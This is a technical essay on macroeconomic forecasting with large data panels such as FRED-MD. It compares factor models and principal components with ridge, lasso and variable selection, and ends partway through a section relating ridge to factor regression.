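# Factors versus regularisation and variable selection in macroeconomic forecasting, and what each lets a forecaster explain

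## Forecasting with more data series than the sample can support

Macroeconomic forecasters predict economy-wide quantities, such as inflation, industrial production or unemployment, months or quarters ahead. Central banks use these forecasts when they set interest rates, because a change in rates takes a long time to affect prices and jobs. Forecasters work from a panel, a set of data series that cover the same months or quarters. For the United States, they can easily get a panel of more than a hundred monthly series, ranging from factory overtime to the yen's exchange rate, but longer histories are hard to get. The standard series start in 1959, so a forecaster in 2026 has roughly 800 monthly observations of each, and fewer if the 1960s seem a poor guide to the present.

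*Macroeconomic Forecasting and Machine Learning* (Chi, Fan and colleagues, 2025) uses "big data" to mean that the model is complex relative to the number of observations, even if the dataset is small. It distinguishes two remedies. The first compresses the data series into a few factors, unobserved variables that each move many series at once, and forecasts from those. The second, regularisation, keeps the original series and restrains the model, for example with a penalty that pulls coefficients towards zero. Variable selection, which drops most series, and tree ensembles, which combine many decision trees, also work on the original series.

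Factors and variable selection are often thought to offer different kinds of explanation. Wang, Zhu and Yu (2020), in *Variable Selection in Macroeconomic Forecasting with Many Predictors*, associate factors with large aggregate shocks, such as those to demand or supply, but say that a factor forecast "cannot identify which predictors influence the target variable". They argue that variable selection shows the direction and size of each predictor's effect. How far this distinction holds depends partly on why a forecaster needs either method, which is mostly that the sample is too small for the number of series.

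### The FRED-MD panel

Much of the American evidence comes from one public dataset, *FRED-MD*. McCracken and Ng (2015) built it with the data staff of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, and it contains 134 monthly US series beginning in January 1959. Before *FRED-MD*, researchers mostly assembled their own panels, usually from a subscription database whose licence barred redistribution. The work involved so many small judgements that two people could start with the same raw numbers and produce different panels.

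The series fall into eight groups: output and income; the labour market; housing; consumption, orders and inventories; money and credit; interest and exchange rates; prices; and the stock market. The number of series changes as agencies discontinue some and the St. Louis staff add others. *FRED-QD* (McCracken and Ng, 2021), a paper on the quarterly sister panel, gives 128 for the monthly one. *At-Risk Transformation for U.S. Recession Prediction* (2026) gives 126 and drops four for gaps or erratic behaviour, leaving 122. *Deep-π* (Montes-Galdón, 2026), a neural-network model of trend inflation, also uses 122 indicators, over the 671 months from February 1970 to December 2025.

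Before using these series in a regression, forecasters make each one stationary, meaning that its average and variability no longer drift over time. Industrial production has grown for most of a century, and any two growing series correlate strongly whether or not one helps to predict the other. FRED-MD includes a recommended transformation for each series. Industrial production becomes the change in its logarithm, which is close to a monthly growth rate. The unemployment rate becomes its monthly change, and housing starts need only a logarithm. Hourly earnings and the money stock get a second difference of the logarithm, so the model uses the change in their growth rates. When a forecast is explained, a contribution from "hourly earnings" is therefore a contribution from the acceleration of earnings.

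The forecaster then standardises each series by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so that its units do not affect how much weight it gets. McCracken and Ng also discard any value more than ten interquartile ranges from the series' median and fill the gap with an estimate from the rest of the panel. *Principal Component Analysis for a Mix of Stationary and Nonstationary Variables* (2026) points out two drawbacks of preparing data this way: someone has to choose the transformation for each series, and monthly growth in industrial production fluctuates a good deal around the business cycle that forecasters care about.

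### The direct forecast

Most of the forecasting models in this literature have a simple frame. Let y(t+h) be the target h months after month t, and let x₁(t), …, x_k(t) be the k transformed series available in month t. The linear version is

y(t+h) = a + b₁x₁(t) + b₂x₂(t) + … + b_k x_k(t) + e(t+h)

where e(t+h) is whatever the panel cannot predict. Econometricians call this a direct forecast because a separate regression for each horizon links today's data straight to the outcome. (The alternative is to predict next month, feed the prediction back in, and repeat.) For industrial production, McCracken and Ng define the target as (1200/h) × ln(IP(t+h)/IP(t)), the average growth rate over the coming h months in per cent a year. For consumer prices they subtract the current month's inflation rate, so that the regression predicts how far inflation will move from where it is.

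Adding lags quickly increases the number of coefficients. Wang and colleagues select predictors from the current value and five lags of each of 128 series, which gives 768 candidates, more than the number of months in their sample. Even without lags, the panel has too many series for ordinary regression to work well.

### What estimation adds to the error

Suppose the target equals some true function of the predictors plus noise with variance σ². A forecaster estimates the function from past data and applies it to a new month. The expected squared error of the forecast then has three parts, in the decomposition that Rosset and Tibshirani (2017), in *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression*, set out:

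expected squared error = σ² + squared bias + estimation variance

No forecaster using this panel can reduce the noise σ². Bias is the error that would remain if the forecaster could average the estimates from endless samples of the same length. It arises when a model is too rigid or deliberately pulls its coefficients towards zero. Estimation variance arises because the forecaster has only one sample, and a different stretch of history would have produced different coefficients.

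Ordinary least squares, which picks the coefficients with the smallest sum of squared errors in the sample, has no bias if the true relation is linear. It pays for this entirely in variance, and for normally distributed predictors the price is exact:

estimation variance = σ² × k/(T − k − 1)

with T the number of observations. The proof is short, and Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration*, give it in three lines. Write X for the table of T months by k series. Given X, the estimated coefficients scatter around the true ones with covariance σ²(X′X)⁻¹. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the predictors, (X′X)⁻¹ is on average Σ⁻¹/(T − k − 1). A new month's predictors bring in a factor of Σ, which cancels Σ⁻¹ and leaves a k-by-k identity matrix, whose diagonal sums to k.

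*Economic Predictions with Big Data* (Giannone, Lenza and Primiceri, 2017) has a typical dataset, with 130 predictors of monthly growth in industrial production and 659 months of data, from February 1960 to December 2014. With least squares, estimation error would add 130/528, or about 0.25, to a noise variance of 1. With 200 observations, or fifty years of quarterly data, it would add 130/69, or about 1.9, which is nearly twice the noise variance.

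| Observations (T) | Average squared error inside the sample | Added by estimation | Expected squared error of a new forecast | Predictable share needed to beat the plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 659 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 20% |
| 400 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 1.48 | 33% |
| 200 | 0.35 | 1.88 | 2.88 | 65% |
| 150 | 0.13 | 6.84 | 7.84 | 87% |

*Least squares with 130 normally distributed predictors. Errors are multiples of the noise variance, and the calculation leaves out the small cost of estimating the intercept.*

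The second column can mislead, because as the sample shrinks the regression fits the past better while its forecasts get worse. With 130 free coefficients, it can fit the noise. The last column compares least squares with ignoring the panel and always predicting the historical average. That forecast misses the predictable part of the target but requires estimating only the average. Least squares does better only if the predictable part makes up more than k/(T − 1) of the target's total variance. Giannone and colleagues set the predictable share at 5, 25 and 50 per cent in their simulations, to cover the range in their real applications. At 200 observations, a regression on all 130 series would lose to the historical average throughout that range. At 659, it would win when the share is 25 or 50 per cent and lose when it is 5 per cent.

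A rougher rule is common in teaching. The textbook chapter *Prediction with Many Regressors and Big Data* puts the loss at about k/T for k regressors and T observations. This is accurate enough for its example of 38 regressors and 1,966 observations, where the loss is about 2 per cent. For 130 regressors and 200 observations, the rule gives 65 per cent, about a third of the correct figure.

Even the exact formula is probably optimistic about macroeconomic data. In simulations with 100 observations and 50 predictors, Rosset and Tibshirani found it extremely accurate for normal predictors but clearly too low for predictors with heavy tails (frequent extreme values). Economic series have such tails, as the monetary base did during the financial crisis. The formula also assumes that observations are independent, but neighbouring months resemble each other, and two twelve-month growth rates that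 start a month apart share eleven of their months. As a result, 659 monthly observations hold less information than 659 independent ones would.

The same algebra shows why discarding information can improve a forecast. Sudjianto and Burakov compare a regression on all k predictors with one on r fixed combinations of them, and find that the smaller regression forecasts better whenever the signal it loses has a variance below σ²(k − r)/(T − k − 1). With 659 months of data, eight combinations of the 130 series forecast better than the full set if the variance of the lost signal is less than 0.23 times the noise variance. With 200 observations, that limit rises to 1.77 times. If the loss were 0.1 times the noise variance, the full regression would need 1,351 months of data, more than 110 years, to match the eight combinations. The result assumes that the forecaster fixed the combinations before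 seeing the sample, whereas in practice factors are estimated from the same panel, so these figures are only a guide to the size of the gain. Regularisation makes a similar trade in a different way, accepting some bias to remove a lot of variance.

### Collinearity

Many series in FRED-MD are near-duplicates. It includes both total industrial production and manufacturing production, and the yields on one-, five- and ten-year Treasury bonds rise and fall together. Statisticians call this collinearity, meaning that some predictors are close to being combinations of others. On average, collinearity doesn't make the variance problem worse. The matrix Σ dropped out of the formula above, so for normal predictors the expected loss in accuracy is the same whether the 130 series are unrelated or nearly identical.

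Collinearity makes the individual coefficients imprecise. Compared with the uncorrelated case, a correlation of 0.95 between two standardised series makes the variance of each estimated coefficient about ten times as large, but roughly halves the variance of their sum. Since the two series nearly always move together, the forecast depends mainly on the sum, and it can be good even when the split between the coefficients is close to arbitrary. This holds only while the series stay correlated. If they diverge in some unusual month, a regression that gave one a large positive coefficient and the other a large negative one can produce an absurd forecast.

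The usual explanation for so much shared movement is a factor structure, in which each series is the sum of a common component and an idiosyncratic one. The common component is the sum of a few factors, each multiplied by a loading, the coefficient that sets how strongly that series moves with the factor. The idiosyncratic component belongs mostly to that series alone. If this structure holds, 130 series contain far fewer than 130 separate pieces of information about the general state of the economy.

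The best forecasting equation may still contain many series. A sparse model gives weight to a few of the original series and none to the rest, while a dense model gives some weight to most of them, usually a little each. Giannone and colleagues stress that whether a model is sparse or dense depends on what one counts. If only the first principal component of the panel (the weighted combination that captures the most joint variation) helps to predict the target, the model is sparse in components but dense in the original series, because that component mixes all of them. They define sparsity in terms of the original series, which is also the sense that matters to anyone who wants to name the variables behind a forecast. A dropped series may still be relevant. As Wang and colleagues note, dropping it implies only that it adds little once the chosen series are in the equation.

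### Testing a forecast on the past

Fit inside the sample is misleading, so forecasters compare methods with a pseudo-out-of-sample test. They pick a past month, estimate the model using only earlier observations, forecast, and record the error against the actual outcome. Then they move forward a month and repeat. The usual score is a relative error, the model's mean squared error (or its square root) divided by that of a simple benchmark, so values below 1 mean improvement. McCracken and Ng start one of their tests in January 1970, when a sample that begins in March 1960 has fewer than 120 months, too few for least squares on 130 series to have a unique solution.

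The test is called "pseudo" because the forecaster already knows the outcomes, and that knowledge can affect the results in several ways. McCracken and Ng, for example, chose the number of lags using data up to 2003 and kept it fixed for forecasts from 1970 onwards. This is reasonable for comparing datasets, but a forecaster in 1970 could not have done it. A model trained on revised data also has better information than forecasters had at the time. Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar (2026), in *MACROCAST*, cite average revisions to US GDP growth of more than one percentage point at an annual rate. They add a newer problem, which is that large forecasting models are trained in advance on huge collections of time series that may include the outcomes the models are tested on. Using the data as they stood at the time partly solves the revision problem. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis' *FRED-MD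 and FRED-QD* page offers monthly snapshots of the panel back to August 1999, though many studies still use the latest file.

### Two questions about a forecast

Suppose a model predicts that industrial production will grow by 1 per cent over the next year, against a historical average of 2.5. A policymaker who asks why might want to know which broad economic condition the forecast reflects, such as a general slowdown in activity or tight credit. Answering that requires a reason to attach an economic name to a pattern that runs through many series. Or the policymaker might want to know how much each series moved the forecast. In a linear model, the contribution of a series is its coefficient times its current distance from its average, and the contributions add up to the full gap of 1.5 percentage points.

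People often treat the two as the same, and collinearity shows why that is risky. With the pair of series above, a forecaster could be confident that weak production is lowering the forecast but have no good grounds for dividing the effect between total and manufacturing output. Forecasters commonly avoid this problem by adding up contributions by group. Montes-Galdón sorts the indicators into nine groups and attributes 41 to 52 per cent of the rise in one measure of US trend inflation after the pandemic to employment.

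Neither kind of answer is by itself a claim about causes. A predictive coefficient measures how a series and the later outcome have moved together, given the other series in the model. For example, building permits may fall before employment does because higher interest rates depress both. If so, a government that issued more permits would change the forecast but not employment. Giannone and colleagues consider structural interpretations of such models unwarranted in most cases because the models are built to predict. Grouping does not solve this problem. Montes-Galdón warns that the nine groups are not structural shocks, since employment reflects both how many people want to work and how many workers firms want to hire.

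## How factors compress a panel of series

The standard method of forecasting from factors comes from two 2002 papers by Stock and Watson. *Forecasting Using Principal Components From a Large Number of Predictors* proves that the method's forecasts approach those from the true factors as the numbers of series and months both grow. *Macroeconomic Forecasting Using Diffusion Indexes* applies the method to four measures of US activity and four of prices, with up to 215 predictors. Economists still call these diffusion-index forecasts, after the indexes that business-cycle analysts once compiled to summarise common movement.

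With r factors, the model has two parts, one for each series in the panel and one for the target:

x_i(t) = λ_i1 F₁(t) + … + λ_ir F_r(t) + e_i(t)

y(t+h) = a + β₁F₁(t) + … + β_r F_r(t) + lags of the target + ε(t+h)

The λs are loadings and e_i(t) is the idiosyncratic component of series i. The forecaster estimates both the factors and the loadings from the panel, because neither is observed.

### The forecast step by step

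1. Transform and standardise each series, using only data up to the month of the forecast.
2. Compute the covariance matrix of the N series and take the eigenvectors that belong to its r largest eigenvalues. Each eigenvector is a list of N weights, one per series, and its eigenvalue is the variance that the weighted combination captures.
3. For each month, multiply the series by the weights and add up. This gives r numbers a month, the first r principal components, which serve as the estimated factors.
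4. Regress the target on the components and, if they help, on lags of the target's own growth. For a twelve-month forecast made in January 1970, the last usable observation pairs the components of January 1969 with growth over the following year.
5. Put the latest month's components into the fitted equation. A month later, repeat everything.

The eigenvectors also solve a least-squares problem, giving the r factors and loadings with the smallest sum of squared residuals across all series and months. If some series have gaps, Stock and Watson fill them with predictions from the current factors, estimate the factors again, and repeat until the estimates converge.

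With 200 months of data, estimating coefficients on four components adds about 0.02 to a noise variance of 1, compared with 1.88 for coefficients on all 130 series. The 0.02 doesn't include the error in the components themselves.

A factor forecast is still a linear function of the original series, because each component is a weighted sum of them. The implied coefficient on series i is β₁ times its weight in the first component, plus β₂ times its weight in the second, and so on. Bai and Ng (2006), in *Forecasting Economic Time Series Using Targeted Predictors*, describe a factor forecast as a regression on all the predictors with restricted coefficients. Anyone can therefore compute how much each series adds to the forecast, though that number may not mean much.

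The factors are not unique. Fan, Lou and Yu (2022), in *Are Latent Factor Regression and Sparse Regression Adequate?*, note that one can multiply the factors by any invertible matrix and the loadings by its inverse and get the same panel. The forecast is also the same, so forecasters can ignore the problem unless they want to say what an individual factor represents.

### Why more series help

Suppose a single factor accounts for a fifth of the variance of every series. Any one series is then a poor measure of the factor, because its idiosyncratic component, or noise, has four times the factor's variance. If these components are independent across series, averaging N series divides the noise variance by N. With 130 series, the noise variance falls to 3 per cent of the factor's variance.

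The estimation error also shrinks as N grows when loadings differ across series. If the forecaster knew the loadings, they could estimate one month's factor by regressing that month's N values on the N loadings. The error would be the average of λ_i e_i(t) divided by the average of λ_i², and as N grows, only the numerator goes to zero. In practice the forecaster must also estimate the loadings by comparing each series with the factor over time, so the method needs many months as well as many series.

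Real idiosyncratic components are not independent. Stock and Watson mention alternative measures of the money supply, which move together even after one allows for the common factors, so a tenth such measure adds much less information than a first measure of something else. Their theory permits this correlation if it is weak, meaning that the sum of a typical series' covariances with all the others stays bounded as the panel grows. The condition fails if every pair of idiosyncratic components in the example above has a correlation of 0.1. The noise in the average of 130 series then rises from 3 to 43 per cent of the factor's variance, and with 1,000 series it is still 40 per cent.

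Stock and Watson tested the theory on simulated data by comparing forecasts from estimated factors with forecasts from the true factors, on a scale where 1 means the two are identical. With five factors and 100 periods, the score rose from 0.93 with 100 series to 0.98 with 500. With ten factors, it rose from 0.83 to 0.95. Irrelevant series did little harm in a large panel. A panel of 333 series, a quarter of them unrelated to the factors, scored 0.96, the same as a panel of 250 relevant series. Moderate drift in the loadings over time lowered the score by a few hundredths. The score fell to 0.57, even with the right number of factors, when the simulation combined persistent factors, correlated errors, drifting loadings and irrelevant series.

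On actual data, the benefit of a larger panel is less consistent. Stock and Watson forecast industrial production twelve months ahead using factors alone. When they expanded the panel from the 149 series with complete histories to all 215, their mean squared error fell from 0.59 to 0.52 times that of an autoregression, which forecasts a series from its own past. The same ratio for employment rose from 0.84 to 0.92.

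### Choosing the number of factors

Another component always improves the fit to the panel, even if it captures only noise, so the forecaster needs a rule for stopping. The usual one comes from Bai and Ng (2002), in *Determining the Number of Factors in Approximate Factor Models*. Let V(k) be the average squared residual after fitting k components to the panel. One of their criteria picks the k that minimises

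ln V(k) + k × [(N + T)/(NT)] × ln(min(N, T))

As the panel grows, the reduction in V from a spurious component shrinks roughly in line with 1/min(N, T), while the reduction from a genuine one does not shrink. The penalty must therefore go to zero, but more slowly than 1/min(N, T). With 130 series and 659 months, the penalty is 0.045, so another component must remove at least 4.4 per cent of the variance still unexplained to meet the criterion.

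Standard criteria for choosing regressors fail here because their penalties depend on the number of periods but not the number of series. In Bai and Ng's simulations with 60 series, 500 periods and five true factors, both the Akaike and the Bayesian information criterion chose eight factors, the most allowed. In a panel of this size, the Bayesian penalty is about 0.012 per factor, compared with 0.076 for the formula above, which chose five factors every time. The new criteria still need a large enough panel. With 20 series, 100 periods and five true factors, the same formula chose 3.8 factors on average, and with only ten series it always chose the maximum.

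Other rules use the eigenvalues directly. The eigenvalue of a factor that affects most of the panel keeps growing as series are added, while eigenvalues that reflect idiosyncratic movement stay bounded. Ahn and Horenstein (2013), in *Eigenvalue Ratio Test for the Number of Factors*, rank the eigenvalues and choose the number of factors at which the ratio of one eigenvalue to the next is largest. Onatski (2010), in *Determining the number of factors from empirical distribution of eigenvalues*, uses the fact that the largest idiosyncratic eigenvalues cluster around a single point, and looks for eigenvalues separate from that cluster. This estimator works well even with substantial correlation among the idiosyncratic components.

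Using too few or too many factors can make a forecast much worse. In one of Stock and Watson's simulations, with ten factors, 100 series and 100 periods, the formula above selected too few and scored 0.16, while the correct number scored 0.83. The omitted factors held part of what predicts the target. In another, with two factors, 50 series and only 25 periods, a criterion with a lighter penalty selected too many and scored 0.28 instead of 0.90. Extra factors bring back the estimation variance that compression was meant to remove, and with 25 observations even a few unnecessary coefficients add a lot of it.

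### Components that explain the panel but not the target

All of these rules count the factors in the panel, which may not be the number that helps with a given forecast. Bai and Ng note that a factor can be common to the whole dataset yet have no predictive power for a particular series. Principal components are ranked by how much of the panel they explain, and steps 1 to 3 never use the target. The ranking also depends on which series the panel contains. If a statistical agency published its price indexes in twice as much detail, a price factor would move up the ranking even though the economy had not changed.

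Stock and Watson's results show how much the order can matter.

| Factors used | Industrial production | Personal income | Manufacturing and trade sales | Employment | Consumer prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.06 | 1.03 | 0.98 | 1.01 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| Number chosen by the data | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.99 | 0.71 |

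*Mean squared error of twelve-month forecasts relative to an autoregression, 1970–1998, from Stock and Watson. All the forecasts could also use lags of the target. The last row lets the Bayesian information criterion choose up to twelve factors.*

The first component explains the largest share of the variance of the 215 series, 13.7 per cent, but is nearly useless for forecasting the four measures of activity. The second explains 8.5 per cent and accounts for most of the gain. This is probably because the first component mainly reflects current output and employment, which the target's own lags already cover, while the second draws on interest-rate spreads, unemployment and capacity utilisation. For consumer prices, one factor is best. Choosing the number of factors from the data reduced accuracy in most columns, and for employment it removed nearly all the gain from two factors. The standard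 errors are large (0.31 for the estimate of 0.99), so the smaller differences in the table mean little.

The effect of including lags also differs between consumer prices and industrial production. Dropping past inflation from the equation for consumer prices raised the relative error from 0.71 to 1.30, whereas dropping the lags for industrial production lowered it from 0.63 to 0.52.

The simplest fix keeps the ordinary components but changes which ones enter the forecast. Giovannelli and Proietti (2015), in *On the Selection of Common Factors for Macroeconomic Forecasting*, test each component's significance in a regression for the target. The components are uncorrelated, so the tests are independent, which makes it easy to correct for running many of them. In forecasts of eight variables from 121 quarterly US series, they found that the first few components held nearly all the useful information.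 Skipping some of these sometimes helped a good deal, but components far down the list contributed significantly only for real personal income. This suggests that the ranking problem exists but is usually small in US data, and explains why a method that ignores the target has lasted so well.

### Choosing the series first

Bai and Ng, in their paper on targeted predictors, bring in the target before estimating the factors. Their first procedure tests the series one at a time:

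1. For each series, regress the target on a constant, four lags of the target and that series alone.
2. Keep the series if the absolute t-statistic on it exceeds a threshold, such as 1.65.
3. Compute principal components from the series that remain, and forecast as before.

Testing series one at a time tends to keep many that carry much the same information. Their second procedure ranks the series by usefulness with the elastic net, a penalised regression that considers them all jointly, and takes principal components from the top 30. They chose 30 because, in their experience, principal components behave reasonably well with more than about that many series.

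For consumer prices twelve months ahead, over 1970–2003, factors from all 132 series had a mean squared error of 0.597 relative to an autoregression. Factors from the 30 top-ranked series reduced it to 0.570. Choosing the series with one-at-a-time tests raised it to 0.641 at a loose threshold of 1.28, although the tests helped at a one-month horizon. Putting the series selected by the elastic net directly into the regression, without forming factors, gave 0.754. The 30-series factors also did better than the 132-series factors for employment (0.609 against 0.696) and industrial production (0.513 against 0.551), but worse for retail sales (0.765 against 0.726). In the 1990s they did much worse for industrial production (1.423 against 1.055), and neither set of factors beat the autoregression.

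Selection lets the method adapt somewhat to the forecast horizon. For inflation, interest rates dominated the list of selected series at one month ahead, while the money stock, housing and employment were prominent at twelve months. But selection also means using the target's history twice, once to choose series and once to fit the equation, so chance correlations can affect both steps. Among 132 series unrelated to the target, about 13 would pass a threshold of 1.65 by chance.

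### Weighting the series by the target

Another approach keeps every series but gives more weight to those that move with the target. Partial least squares, the oldest version, gives each standardised series a weight proportional to its covariance with the target, and the weighted sum is the first factor. For a second factor, the forecaster removes the first from the series and the target and repeats the calculation on what is left.

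The three-pass regression filter, from Kelly and Pruitt (2015), in *The three-pass regression filter*, reaches a similar result with ordinary regressions:

1. For each series, regress its values over time on the target's later values. The slope measures how strongly that series moves with what the forecaster wants to predict.
2. For each month, regress that month's N values on the N slopes. The coefficient is the factor for that month.
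3. Regress the target on the factor and forecast.

If one factor isn't enough, the forecaster can repeat the procedure with the residuals from step 3 in place of the target. Kelly and Pruitt show that partial least squares is a special case of this procedure, and that the forecast converges to the best possible one as the number of series and the number of time periods both grow. The forecaster has to specify only how many factors drive the target, no matter how many others drive the panel.

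Scaled principal components, which Huang and co-authors proposed in 2022, use the target to weight the series before combining them. The forecaster regresses the target on each standardised series separately, multiplies the series by its slope, and takes principal components of the rescaled panel. A series with no predictive power has a slope near zero, so it barely affects the components.

Suppose a panel has 100 price series that share one factor and 30 housing series that share another. Each factor accounts for half the variance of its series, and the target has a correlation of 0.5 with the housing factor and none with the price factor. The first ordinary principal component is the price factor, which does not help predict the target. Partial least squares moves most of the weight to housing. In a sample of 200 months, however, the target will typically have a chance correlation of about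 0.07 with the price factor. This gives each price series a weight of 0.05, compared with 0.35 for a housing series, but there are 100 price series and the errors in their weights all have the same sign, so prices account for about 18 per cent of the common variation in the estimated factor. With scaled components, the squares of the weights determine which factor comes first, and the first component is almost entirely housing.

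However, a forecaster who kept two ordinary components would also have found the housing factor, with only one extra coefficient to estimate. Supervised methods help mainly when the useful factor ranks far down among the components, and Giovannelli and Proietti found few such cases. *Revisiting Useful Approaches to Data-Rich Macroeconomic Forecasting*, a staff report from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, gives the target more importance, suggesting that principal components sometimes forecast less accurately than Bayesian regression and averages of forecasts from many small models because those two methods compress the data in a way that explains the target.

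### Weak factors

The averaging argument assumes that each factor affects a large part of the panel, but many probably don't. A factor is weak if its eigenvalue grows more slowly than the number of series, either because it affects only a few of them or because its loadings are small. *New Tests of Equal Forecast Accuracy for Factor-Augmented Regressions with Weaker Loadings* (Margaritella and Stauskas, 2024) describes weak loadings as well documented in practice and warns that they limit how informative a dataset is. If the eigenvalue grows with the square root of the number of series, 130 series estimate the factor about as precisely as 11 series would estimate a strong one.

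The criteria for counting factors can miss a weak one. A panel of 130 standardised series over 200 months has a total variance of 130. If a strong factor accounts for a fifth of the variance of every series, its eigenvalue is about 27, which leaves 103. A housing factor that accounts for a fifth of the variance of just ten series has an eigenvalue of about 3. Under the Bai and Ng formula, the next component must remove 6 per cent of the remaining variance, or about 6, so only the first factor would be kept. That factor summarises the panel reasonably well but leaves out housing information that a construction forecaster needs. Pre-selecting series can help, because ten housing series have more influence on the components in a panel of 30 than in a panel of 130.

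Theory has become more reassuring about loadings that are only mildly weak. Margaritella and Stauskas credit work from 2023 with showing how ordinary principal components behave when loadings are weak. They extend it to forecasters who re-estimate the factors every month, and show that certain tests of whether factors improve a forecast remain valid as long as the loadings are at most moderately weak. None of these methods can capture a movement confined to one series, because it is part of the idiosyncratic component that averaging removes. Fan and colleagues therefore add selected idiosyncratic components back into the regression.

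### Nonlinear compression

Principal components are linear, so a fall in orders of 10 per cent moves a factor exactly ten times as much as a fall of 1 per cent. A simple way to relax this restriction, which Bai and Ng tried, is to add the square of every series to the panel before taking components. For consumer prices at twelve months, doubling the panel reduced the relative error only from 0.597 to 0.585, but taking components from the 30 best of the 264 series and squares reduced it to 0.517. For employment, adding the squares raised the error from 0.696 to 0.734 with the full panel and from 0.609 to 0.677 with the best 30.

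An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses the series more flexibly. It reduces all the series for a month to, say, four values in a narrow middle layer, then reconstructs the original series from those four. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the reconstruction error, and the four values then serve as factors in the usual forecasting regression. If every layer is linear, the best network recovers the same information as the first four principal components. Nonlinear layers let a factor respond differently in a slump and a boom, or capture a combination of events that no weighted sum would pick up.

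This flexibility requires more data. Four principal components of 122 series need 488 loadings. An autoencoder with one layer of 32 units on each side of the four middle values has more than 8,000 weights, and at most about 800 months of data to learn them from. It therefore needs regularisation of its own, such as penalties on the weights or stopping the training early. It also lacks the simple formula that turns a factor forecast into a coefficient for each series. And since an ordinary autoencoder learns to reconstruct the panel, its four values can capture movements unrelated to the target, just as principal components can.

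## How ridge and lasso control variance, and why their forecasts resemble factor forecasts

Ridge and lasso estimate a coefficient for each series, as least squares does, but add a penalty that grows with the size of the coefficients. The penalised coefficients fit the past less closely than the least-squares ones, but they change less from one sample to the next.

### Three penalties

Suppose the forecaster has standardised the k series and subtracted the target's average from it, so that the equation needs no intercept. Let SSE be the sum over T months of the squared differences between the target y(t+h) and the fitted value b₁x₁(t) + … + b_k x_k(t). Least squares minimises SSE. The penalised methods minimise one of these:

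ridge: SSE + ν × Σ b_i²

lasso: SSE + ν × Σ |b_i|

elastic net: SSE + ν × Σ [m|b_i| + (1 − m)b_i²]

*How is Machine Learning Useful for Macroeconomic Forecasting?* (Goulet Coulombe, Leroux and colleagues, 2020) uses the elastic net as the general case, with m = 1 giving lasso and m = 0 giving ridge. If the penalty ν is zero, all three are least squares. As ν rises, the coefficients shrink and the forecast moves towards the historical average. If the predictors were not standardised, employment measured in millions would incur a much larger penalty than employment measured in thousands, because it needs a coefficient a thousand times larger.

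Ridge has an exact solution, b = (X′X + νI)⁻¹X′y, where X is the table of T months by k series and I is the identity matrix. Least squares uses the same formula without νI, which fails when there are more series than months because X′X then has no inverse. Adding ν to the diagonal guarantees an inverse, so ridge can handle 130 series and 60 months. Lasso generally has no formula, so forecasters compute it with an iterative algorithm.

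The two penalties differ most for small coefficients. Reducing a coefficient from 0.02 to 0.01 lowers its absolute value by 0.01 but its square by only 0.0003. Under ridge, shrinking a small coefficient further barely reduces the penalty, so the coefficient stays small but not zero. Under lasso, each unit of shrinkage reduces the penalty by the same amount, however small the coefficient, so a series gets a coefficient of exactly zero if including it would improve the fit by less than the penalty it adds. The elastic net also sets some coefficients to zero, but its squared term tends to give near-duplicate series similar coefficients.

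*Forecasting using a large number of predictors* (De Mol, Giannone and Reichlin, 2008) treats ridge and lasso as Bayesian regressions. Ridge gives the most probable coefficients for a forecaster who believes, before seeing the data, that each one comes from a normal distribution centred on zero. The penalty is the variance of the forecast noise divided by the variance of that distribution, so a forecaster who expects small coefficients uses a large penalty. Lasso corresponds to a double-exponential distribution, which puts more probability very close to zero and far from it, and so suits a forecaster who expects a few series to matter a lot and the rest hardly at all.

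### Setting the penalty on time series

The best penalty depends on how much of the target the panel can predict, which the forecaster doesn't know. In-sample fit can't be used to choose the penalty, because a penalty of zero always fits best. One option is to use an information criterion, as when choosing the number of factors. With lasso, the criterion can add a term for each non-zero coefficient, as it would for each factor.

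Another option is to run a small pseudo-out-of-sample test inside the estimation sample:

1. Choose a grid of penalties, usually evenly spaced in logarithms.
2. For each penalty, estimate the model on the earlier part of the sample and forecast the later part. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues hold back the last 25 per cent.
3. Pick the penalty with the smallest squared error.
4. Estimate the model again on the whole sample with that penalty, and make the actual forecast.

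Boot and Keijsers (2025), in *Diffusion index forecasts under weaker loadings*, choose the ridge penalty using a longer record of past errors. They compute forecasts from 1970 onwards for 100 penalties, and at each later date use the penalty with the lowest squared error so far. They evaluate the method from 1980 onwards, so that each choice is based on at least ten years of errors.

K-fold cross-validation uses the data more fully. The forecaster divides the sample into, say, five parts, predicts each from a model estimated on the other four, and chooses the penalty with the lowest average error. Some months are therefore predicted by a model estimated partly on later ones. This is valid only if the model's errors are not correlated over time, and twelve-month forecasts almost inevitably violate this condition because neighbouring targets share eleven months of growth. If the five parts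 are drawn at random, the outcome for a held-out month can nearly be inferred from the months on either side, which would tend to favour too small a penalty. Using unbroken blocks of months confines the problem to the edges of each block.

In practice, K-fold has done better than this suggests. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues compared the methods on five US series at horizons from one month to two years, for forecasts from 1980 to 2017. For nearly every series and horizon, K-fold was on average at least as good as validation on the most recent data. In autoregressions and factor models, K-fold also did about as well as the Bayesian information criterion, while models tuned on recent data explained a little over one percentage point less of the variance. Most of this shortfall came in recessions. A plausible reason is that settings tuned on several years of expansion are less suited to a recession.

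### One formula for least squares, factors and ridge

Ridge appears to have little in common with a factor regression, since it estimates a coefficient for every series and never computes a component. De Mol and colleagues use a known result to show how close they are. Let d_i be the i-th eigenvalue of X′X/T, which is the variance of the i-th principal component. Let f_i be that component rescaled to have a variance of 1, and let c_i be the least-squares coefficient from regressing the target on it. The forecasts from least squares, factor regression and ridge can all be written as

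forecast = w₁c₁f₁ + w₂c₂f₂ + … + w_k c_k f_k

and they differ only in the weights:

- Least squares has w_i = 1 for every component.
- Factor regression has w_i = 1 for the first r components and 0 for the rest.
- Ridge has w_i = d_i/(d_i + ν/T).

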